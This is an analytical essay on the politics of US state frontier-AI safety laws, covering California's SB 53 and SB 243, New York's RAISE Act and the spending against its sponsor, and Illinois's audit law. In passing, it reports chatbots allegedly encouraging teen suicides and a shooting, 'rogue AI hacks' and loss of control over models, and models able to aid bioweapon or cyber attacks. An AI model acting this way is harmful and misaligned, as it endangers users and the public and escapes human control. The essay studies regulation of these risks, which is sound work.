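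Wiener used the prospect of a crisis to warn the industry. When Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator, asked how the state could be sure it wouldn't stifle innovation, he replied that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, "there will be a strong reaction" that could harm innovation more. Companies that believed this had a reason to accept a mild law early, much as food and drug companies in the 1930s had preferred a weak law to another campaign.

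### A chatbot law with named victims

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations to meet a person's social needs. Supporters could point to victims the public knew by name. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Garcia testified for the bill. In August 2025, shortly before the final votes, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it.

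SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Unlike SB 53, it lets people harmed by a violation sue the company themselves.

The deaths received wide news coverage, and parents could easily imagine the same thing happening at home. The disasters SB 53 addressed were hypothetical and had no identifiable victims. Yet industry groups objected to both bills and won concessions on both. Padilla's bill also lost its requirement for outside audits and its limits on reward techniques that keep people using a chatbot. Common Sense Media withdrew its support because of the changes. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots.

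The same legislature and governor handled both laws in the same year, so a change in political leadership cannot explain their differences. The two laws show that a modest AI safety law could pass in California without a publicized death, and that a bill could be weakened despite publicized deaths. They cannot show whether SB 243 would have passed without the parents, or whether SB 53 would have kept its audits if a frontier model had killed someone, because they also differ in subject, authors and the companies they cover. SB 243's right to sue may reflect the influence of families who were already in court. That would fit the drug laws, where disasters more clearly affected what the laws contained than whether they passed, but one pair of laws is too little to establish a pattern.

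### Lower costs or existing practice

SB 53 may have passed because Wiener, acting as a policy entrepreneur, reduced the burden it placed on developers until opponents no longer cared enough to stop it. It may instead have passed because it mostly required what developers were already doing, and so imposed little burden to begin with.

There is good evidence that the law followed existing practice. The Legislature declared in the statute that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did. The sponsors called the new requirements minimal compared with companies' voluntary efforts, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). These statements all came from supporters, who wanted the bill to sound easy to comply with,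 but the companies had published such frameworks.

A developer's incentive to lobby against a safety rule depends on how much the rule adds to its costs. In the earlier invented example, the rule cost each developer $10 million a year. If a developer already spends $9 million of that voluntarily, the rule adds only $1 million, and the developer has one-tenth as much reason to fight it.

But the law went beyond existing practice in some ways. A developer could previously abandon its framework without breaking any law, but now it faces a fine for failing to follow it. The incident reports and quarterly summaries to the state were also new legal duties. Nine business groups still had objections, perhaps because they were thinking about later amendments. By Wilson's reasoning about new and existing policies, a legislature can add audits or larger fines to SB 53 more easily than it could have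 passed them without an existing law to amend.

The two explanations largely describe the same strategy. Wiener lowered the cost to the leading companies by choosing duties they had already accepted, but someone still had to write the bill, bargain with the governor and the trade groups, and try again after a veto. SB 53 is a case of entrepreneurial politics without a scandal or crisis. It contradicts the popular version of Wilson's claim, but only weakly, because the companies had so little to lose. SB 1047 is more informative about expensive rules. The Legislature passed that bill without a crisis and against much heavier opposition, but it did not become law.

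### The law's first year

The law took effect in January 2026. In February, in the first public accusation under the law, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without keeping its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance". Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, so the Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court.

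Outsiders still have little evidence about how well companies comply. The state's first annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 1, 2027, and they will not name the companies. There may also be few whistleblower reports, because the new protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, although other employees keep their rights under general California law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treated important choices about how to implement the law as open.

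The September 2025 concessions mattered more once AI systems began to cause security incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. The July 2025 draft had counted a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if it damaged property, but the final law requires death or bodily injury. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report that Newsom had signed new bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September 2026.

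## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against its author

New York's Legislature passed a frontier AI safety bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than the California law until Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on replacing most of it. One of its two sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then ran for Congress, and a super PAC with money from AI investors and executives spent about $8 million to defeat him. Even when an industry loses in a legislature, it may still discourage other policy entrepreneurs by campaigning against a bill's sponsor.

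### The governor's rewrite

Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote a bill whose central rule was much like that of California's SB 1047. The rule barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Supporters again had no AI disaster to cite. Two industry groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, lobbied against the bill and lost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

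The table compares three New York State Senate texts: the bill as Gounardes introduced it (*Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the amended version that the Legislature passed, and the final law (*An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release of a dangerous model** | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
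| **Annual outside audit** | Required | None | None |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | None | None |
| **Size threshold, besides computing power** | $100 million in training costs | $100 million in training costs | $500 million in revenue for most duties |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, for fewer kinds of incident |
| **Maximum penalty** | 5% of the cost of training compute, 15% for repeat offenses | $10 million, $30 million for repeat offenses | $1 million, $3 million for repeat offenses |

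A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can sign it once legislative leaders agree to change it the following year, through what is called a chapter amendment. In December 2025 Governor Hochul sent back a draft that replaced the RAISE Act's text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The talks stalled at first. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul treated the draft as her best offer and that legislators could not accept a bill weakened that much. Legislative leaders then won some changes, and Hochul signed the Act on December 19. She signed the agreed amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

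The final law is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways, and these are probably what the legislators won back. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the large developers pay its costs. These developers must also file a statement naming their owners or face a fine of $1,000 a day.

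But the shorter deadline now applies to fewer events. The June text would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, developers must report theft or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. SB 53 has the same limit. The attorney general also lost the power to ask a court to stop a violation, and can now sue only for fines.

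The industry wanted a weaker law. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reports that Hochul's draft removed key provisions that technology companies opposed. San Francisco Public Press traced a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign, funded by California technology interests, that had run in New York and California since mid-2025. The American Prospect reported that some interests that favored the new language had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores blamed pressure from the largest companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*.

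It is less clear that the industry dictated the text. In Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, unnamed sources said that Hochul's draft went beyond what the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked for, and that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Hochul may have wanted to match California's law for its own sake. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the signed law for matching California's, saying it would reduce the "patchwork" of state rules.

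### Whether any audit duty survived

Published accounts differ on whether the RAISE Act requires audits. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among the Act's obligations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York passed an audit requirement and then quietly stripped it during the negotiations.

The bill texts contradict both. The March 2025 version would have made each large developer hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The bill no longer contained that duty or the whistleblower protections when the Legislature passed it in June, so Hochul's negotiators did not remove the audit requirement. The final law makes a developer describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part before a release. It does not require anyone to check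 whether the developer followed its own framework. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also concludes that the final law omits audits. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a New York State Senate bill to require third-party verification, which suggests that the Act does not already require it.

As amended, the Act adds little to the costs of companies that already comply with SB 53. One of Transformer's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill. The final law is therefore weak evidence that a costly rule can pass without a scandal or crisis. The June bill is more informative because New York's Legislature, like California's in 2024, passed an expensive rule over organized opposition and without a disaster. In both states, the governor kept that rule from becoming law.

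### The campaign against Bores

Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, a Manhattan seat that Representative Jerrold Nadler was giving up. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025, two months after the RAISE Act passed. It wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws, which is its main dispute with the safety groups. Federal filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show that the super PAC and its affiliates spent $8.2 million against Bores. They spent $37.6 million in 50 races, and nearly all their spending against candidates targeted Bores.

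By then Leading the Future had nothing left to gain from the RAISE Act itself. It supported the final law and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Beating him would keep him out of Congress, where he might push for a similar national law, and might also warn other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described the warning to Fortune as a promise to target anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026).

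Bores's supporters understood the campaign against him the same way and used it to recruit others. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider supporting Alex Bores* told readers the industry wanted to show that anyone who stood up to the big AI companies was "doomed".

On June 23, 2026, Bores lost to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher. With 94% of ballot scanners reporting, Lasher had 39.0% of the vote and Bores 35.0%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026).

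### Why Bores lost

Bores's allies outspent his attackers, whose $8 million of advertising could have cost a candidate four points if unanswered. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from filings that Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, spent a combined $21.3 million on Bores, which leaves about $13 million spent in his favor. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers pro-safety super PACs generally.

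Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him in February (Ballotpedia, *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*). Lasher had been Hochul's policy director, and she endorsed him too (West Side Spirit, *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*). Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was the favorite.

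Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centers. A voter who wanted AI safety rules could vote for either man, so the primary was a poor test of whether such voters exist. Few people were voting on AI. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues.

Some of Bores's supporters think the attacks helped him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. He added that the group did not celebrate the result. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that a March poll for Public First Action, taken after nearly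 $2 million in attack ads, had Bores at 20%, a point ahead of Lasher.

This evidence comes from Bores's own side, and Public First had spent about $600,000 promoting him by the time of the poll. Little-known candidates also tend to gain support as a campaign goes on. The attacks surely made a state legislator nationally famous, and Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". It is impossible to tell from one race whether the attacks won him more votes than they lost him. Lasher's local backing is enough to explain the result.

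### Who paid

Four people gave $75 million of the Leading the Future network's $80.8 million, according to filings that Citation Needed compiled. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. Olson's free-rider problem hardly arises in a group this small, because each donor can see that the campaign depends on their own contribution.

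The group said it had raised $125 million in 2025, a figure that NOTUS explains includes affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The main committee's report, on the Federal Election Commission's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), lists $50.3 million in receipts and $39.3 million left at the end of the year. Meta runs separate super PACs. It put $45 million into one that fights state AI bills, and Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports that it was putting $65 million into two more.

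Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Its main organization, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic disclosed a $20 million gift in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift can be used to influence an election. The restriction may have little effect, since a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns.

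Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, which may spend it on elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Filings collected by Transformer show that several other Anthropic employees gave between $250,000 and $1 million.

Public First has a separate super PAC for each party. The Democratic one, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had spent $18.5 million on races by December, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and about three-quarters of the money it had raised by September came from the nonprofit. The Republican one had spent $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Their combined $26.4 million was comparable to Leading the Future's $37.6 million, but voters could not find out who had supplied most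 of the safety side's money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized the groups for this.

### The November elections

In July 2026 both networks seemed to be winning. CNBC counted 25 primary victories and one defeat among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed. Of the candidates Public First had backed, only Bores had lost.

These records are a poor measure of influence, because a super PAC can win often by giving to candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modeled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for removing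 Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

The AI groups mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. Sledge found that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. He attributed this to public anger over data centers and jobs. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26, although it had reported $34 million in cash on hand, according to the summary of Sledge's article in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

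The most it spent on a competitive race was about $5 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so these losses were partly due to party, and Republicans without AI money might have lost those seats too. But even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

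### Deterrence and counter-organization

A campaign like the one against Bores can be worth its price even if it changes few votes. In the earlier invented example, a safety rule cost eight developers $80 million a year, or $800 million over ten years. An $8 million campaign would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such law by one percentage point. It could do that just by convincing legislators in other states that sponsoring a bill could end their careers. Few of them have a rich donor to protect them, and the public that would benefit from their bills won't organize to defend them.

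There is little sign so far that the threat worked. After beating Bores, Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda, and told both groups of donors that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia attacked the AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. But these are only the visible cases, and nobody has counted any legislators who decided not to write a bill, since they would leave no record.

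The campaign against Bores also helped supporters of AI safeguards raise money. Public First Action took in $20 million during the ten days around the primary, bringing its total to more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers credited a backlash against the industry side's spending. A state legislator considering a safety bill in 2026 could therefore expect both well-funded opposition and well-funded support, as Bores had when he narrowly lost.

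Neither network existed when New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Both sides can now reward or punish politicians, so the conflict has become interest-group politics in Cameron's version of the typology. In Wilson's table, the benefit is still diffuse, although Anthropic may have a commercial interest of its own. The RAISE Act itself belongs under entrepreneurial politics because its sponsors won their votes before the safety side had this money.

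Kovacevich disputes who started the escalation. He told Fortune that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state safety laws. If he is right, the super PAC was also a case of counter-organization, with each side mobilizing in response to the other.

### Callander's race between policymakers and industry

Callander warned in 2025 that the AI industry might outgrow its regulators. In his account, an industry must deliver votes to turn its wealth into power, and its ability to deliver them depends on how many voters work in it or rely on it, how much the public sympathizes with it, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where they can swing elections.

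The 2026 elections fit this account fairly well. The AI industry had plenty of money but little public sympathy, and its most visible local presence was data centers, which many voters wanted to keep out. Its money alone won few close races. Callander had cited the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, but White judges that crypto super PACs are now much less dominant, so an industry can lose political power while still rich.

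The industry did better in Albany, where the RAISE Act lost its ban on dangerous releases and its maximum fines fell by 90%. Few voters follow a negotiation over a chapter amendment, so unpopularity hurts an industry less there than in an election. Callander's race may therefore depend more on lobbying than on campaign spending. The New York case supports this only in part, because Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked.

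Callander also suggested that governments could keep the industry from overwhelming politics by dividing it. He hoped that rival companies would then reveal what they knew about the technology as they lobbied against each other. The industry has since divided on its own. When Anthropic announced its second gift to Public First Action, it cited the software vulnerabilities its own model had found and argued that transparency laws like the ones it had supported were no longer sufficient. It asked for independent evaluation of the most dangerous models and for the government to have the power to block their deployment. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban on dangerous releases before Hochul rewrote it.

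## Illinois's audit law of 2026

Illinois kept annual outside audits in its frontier AI bill, SB 315, while California and New York each dropped them from their bills before the bills became law. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House 110 to 0 six days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it regulates, supported it. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected to the audits. Wilson expected companies to fight safety laws that impose costs on them, so this law fits entrepreneurial politics least well of the three.

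### What the Act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53. These are 10^26 computing operations, $500 million in annual revenue for most duties and, for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) mistakenly gives the damage threshold as $1 million.

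Press accounts also disagree about when the law starts because it starts in stages. From January 1, 2027, large developers must file a statement naming their owners and pay the state's costs of administering the Act. From January 1, 2028, they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. The Act sets no separate start date for whistleblower protections or for the requirement to report incidents within 72 hours, so both begin when the law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives that date as January 1, 2027.

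The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights in place.

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the information the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the information on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

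These audits test whether a company kept the promises in its framework. The Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53 and helped shape the Illinois bill. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, pointed out to Dougherty that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky. The audits also give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since a vague promise is harder to break. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Even so, the Illinois attorney general will have an outsider's report to start from, which California's attorney general does not get under SB 53.

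A developer can comply with the law by following federal rules, if they are strict enough. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California and New York apply this test only to incident reporting, while Illinois also requires the federal rules to include an equivalent audit. A weak federal standard would therefore not release companies from the Illinois audit unless Congress overrode the state law.

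### From a liability shield to an audit law

In February 2026, Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced a very different bill in the Illinois Senate. SB 3444 would have shielded frontier developers that published a safety plan from liability for catastrophes, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The shield covered 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called its approach "pretty indefensible" in an interview for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

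SB 3444 is an almost pure example of client politics. A few developers would have gained a great deal, and the losses would have fallen on people who do not yet know they will be harmed. But clients do best when a bill gets little public attention, and Anthropic, a competitor, publicly called this one a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed a child.

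On May 13, with about two weeks left in the session, Senate Democrats announced a package of eight AI bills. Cunningham now said the aim was a "de facto national standard" modeled on California and New York, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*. For one of the eight, SB 315, sponsor Senator Mary Edly-Allen used a bill pending since January 2025, and a floor amendment replaced its entire text, as Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and called its blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

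The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes the lobbying against it as fierce, but OpenAI and Anthropic took no part. The opponents had only two weeks between the announcement and the House vote.

The opponents' best argument was that nobody had settled what an AI safety audit is. TechNet's representative said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that nothing in the first draft would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Amendments then specified who could perform an audit and what it had to cover, protected confidential information, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate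 Republicans and the state's emergency management agency had requested the changes, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). The changes eased some Republicans' concerns but not TechNet's. The audit requirement stayed in the bill, unlike in California, where it was dropped during negotiations.

### The incidents that supporters cited

At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that the harms were not theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI systems to attack a municipal water and drainage utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

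Didech spoke after both votes, so his remarks are better evidence of how he justified the law than of why the Legislature passed it. Nothing indicates that any of these incidents rescued a stalled bill, as the thalidomide story did in 1962. According to Schweikert, legislators said in May that they were acting then because the federal government had not. In a statement on the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Edly-Allen described the law as a safeguard "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

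The remedy came before the incidents, which served as illustrations, and two of them also fit the law poorly. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a chatbot encouraging a person to commit a shooting, because the model has neither helped with a weapon of mass destruction nor acted on its own. For the same reason, it may not cover a person using AI to attack a water utility.

Mythos comes closest to being a focusing event. Anthropic's warning about it was public before the votes and concerned cyberattacks, which the Act does address. Mythos may have mattered mostly through its effect on Anthropic, which no longer considered transparency laws sufficient, as Terms.Law (2026) reports. Wisor also testified to senators that three leading developers had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. These warnings from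 companies about their own products probably made the bill easier to defend, but they did not cause a public outcry that legislators had to answer.

### Why a company might support a rule on itself

An audit is cheap for a company of this size. If it cost $5 million a year (again, an invented number), a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of that revenue on it, so even a small advantage could make the law worth supporting.

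One possible motive is conviction, and Anthropic has the better claim to it because SB 3261 would have exposed the company to lawsuits. In June, about two weeks after the Illinois House voted, Anthropic also asked for governments to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). A company that wanted only a mild law would have had little reason to ask for a much harsher one. But asking carries little risk when Congress is unlikely to agree.

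Concern for reputation could produce the same behavior. Customers cannot tell whether a developer's safety claims are true, so a careful developer gains if an outsider confirms them. As with SB 53, it gains more if its rivals face the same duty. Supporting the bill was also good publicity. Anthropic was the first AI lab to support it, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats, and its representatives attended the signing.

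OpenAI gave a more practical reason. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes the company's strategy, which it calls reverse federalism. States pass laws that mirror one another until the country has a national standard in practice, and Congress can then adopt it. Illinois legislators estimated that their state, California and New York have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, so developers would probably follow the three laws everywhere.

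The desire for uniform rules does not fully explain OpenAI's support, because the audits made the laws less uniform. Jeremy Kudon, who directs a startup coalition called the American Innovators Network, complained to senators that Illinois had broken the principle that three states would follow the same framework. According to Terms.Law, OpenAI had pressed Governor Hochul to match California instead of going beyond it. It could have asked Illinois to match California too, but Lehane lists independent audits among the core elements that other states should copy.

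He also warns against "policy creep" and says states should not conduct highly technical reviews. This suggests OpenAI saw the Illinois law as a good place to stop. If other states copy it and go no further, the company avoids the rule Wisor wants next, which would have outsiders help judge whether a model is ready for release. In the *Daily Herald*, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, called the law a playbook for "a harmonized federal framework". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, saw the same possibility as a danger and asked whether modest standards would "get locked in as the long-term norm".

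Anthropic came under similar suspicion in October 2026, when a federal bill it had drafted leaked to the press. Safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company shows what it is asking for when it circulates a bill. In December, Dario Amodei conceded that the draft would have overridden too much state law, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026). He denied that Anthropic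 had given up on stricter rules and said federal law should mainly set a minimum.

The draft makes it harder to argue that Anthropic acted only out of conviction. But a company trying to burden its rivals would want a costly law, and the advocates complained that this one was too weak.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, which the economist Bruce Yandle named in 1983, is based on the suspicion that a company supports a rule to hurt its competitors. The name comes from Sunday liquor bans, which both groups could support without cooperating or even speaking to each other. The theory predicts that a law will have a public-spirited purpose but details that favor the businesses behind it, because moral campaigners pay less attention to the details.

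Regulatory capture is a broader charge. Companies can shape a rule to serve their interests by aiming it at their competitors or by making it weak for everyone. A weak rule gives small companies no reason to complain, but it gives the public less protection.

In Illinois, the Secure AI Project would be the Baptists, and OpenAI and Anthropic the suspected bootleggers. The companies' support for the bill is weak evidence of their motives, since a sincere company and a bootlegger would both testify in favor. But a bootlegger would want the bill to cover small competitors, would privately ask for amendments that burden its rivals more than itself, and would lose interest in rules that its rivals could meet more easily. A sincere company would sometimes support a rule that put it at a disadvantage.

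The bootlegger theory does badly on the first of these tests. The Act exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework, the audit and the fees, and its civil penalties apply only to large developers. OpenAI testified for an approach focused on the "most capable" models, which would leave smaller companies free to grow. There is less evidence about the amendments. Anthropic was among those who asked for changes, but Schweikert does not say which ones. The extra year and the protection of trade secrets helped every large developer. Anthropic's letters and proposed wording would be better evidence than its public statements.

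Kudon nevertheless argued that the law would hurt startups, calling the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none. That is wrong for any startup below the threshold. His objection to the definition of a frontier model was stronger, because the Act counts the computing power used to train the original model as well as any later fine-tuning. A startup that adapts a very large open-source model for lawyers or doctors might therefore count as a frontier developer, and Kudon predicted that such work could disappear, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). But the startup's main duties, which would be to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, are unlikely to drive it out of business.

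Kudon also said that $500 million is "actually not that much money" in an industry growing this fast, and the Act does not raise the threshold over time. A company that had just crossed it would pay 1% of its revenue for the hypothetical $5 million audit, 40 times the share paid by a company with $20 billion in revenue. This is a real disadvantage for a medium-sized competitor, but a small one compared with the cost of training a frontier model, which keeps out far more companies.

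Auditors are a more obvious beneficiary, since the law creates demand for their work. Beecher Local's report mentions small firms that specialize in evaluating AI and large accounting firms, such as Deloitte and KPMG, as likely auditors. Neither Schweikert nor Dougherty names an auditing firm among the bill's supporters.

There is little evidence that the law shuts out competitors. There is more evidence that OpenAI supported a modest law to head off a stricter one, given its earlier backing for the liability shield and Lehane's warnings about policy creep. The audits will provide further evidence after 2028. A company that wanted audits only for show would probably choose lenient auditors, redact heavily and resist attempts to widen the audits' scope.

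### Which kind of politics it was

The votes look like majoritarian politics, but the law doesn't spread its costs across the public as majoritarian policies do. Large developers must pay even the state's administrative expenses. No House member voted against the bill, and the five senators who did were all Republicans. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classifies its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the law plainly and without criticism.

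Client politics would require the developers to gain at the public's expense. The developers may have gained some protection from stricter laws, but they also openly supported a new duty that California and New York had not imposed on them. SB 3444 fits client politics much better, but legislators passed SB 315 instead.

The law could be classed as interest-group politics because both sides had lobbyists and, by 2026, large campaign funds. The auditors stood to gain, and Anthropic might too if an accident at another company would damage the whole industry. But most of the benefit goes to the public.

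The law is best described as entrepreneurial politics with a divided industry. A few companies pay so that everyone else is safer. Edly-Allen, Didech and the Secure AI Project acted on behalf of people who had not organized, and trade groups fought the provision that cost the most. The division probably explains the lopsided votes, because a legislator who heard TechNet call the audits unworkable could answer that two of the companies facing them disagreed. Wilson had noticed a similar division among the railroads of 1887, but he left it out of his table.

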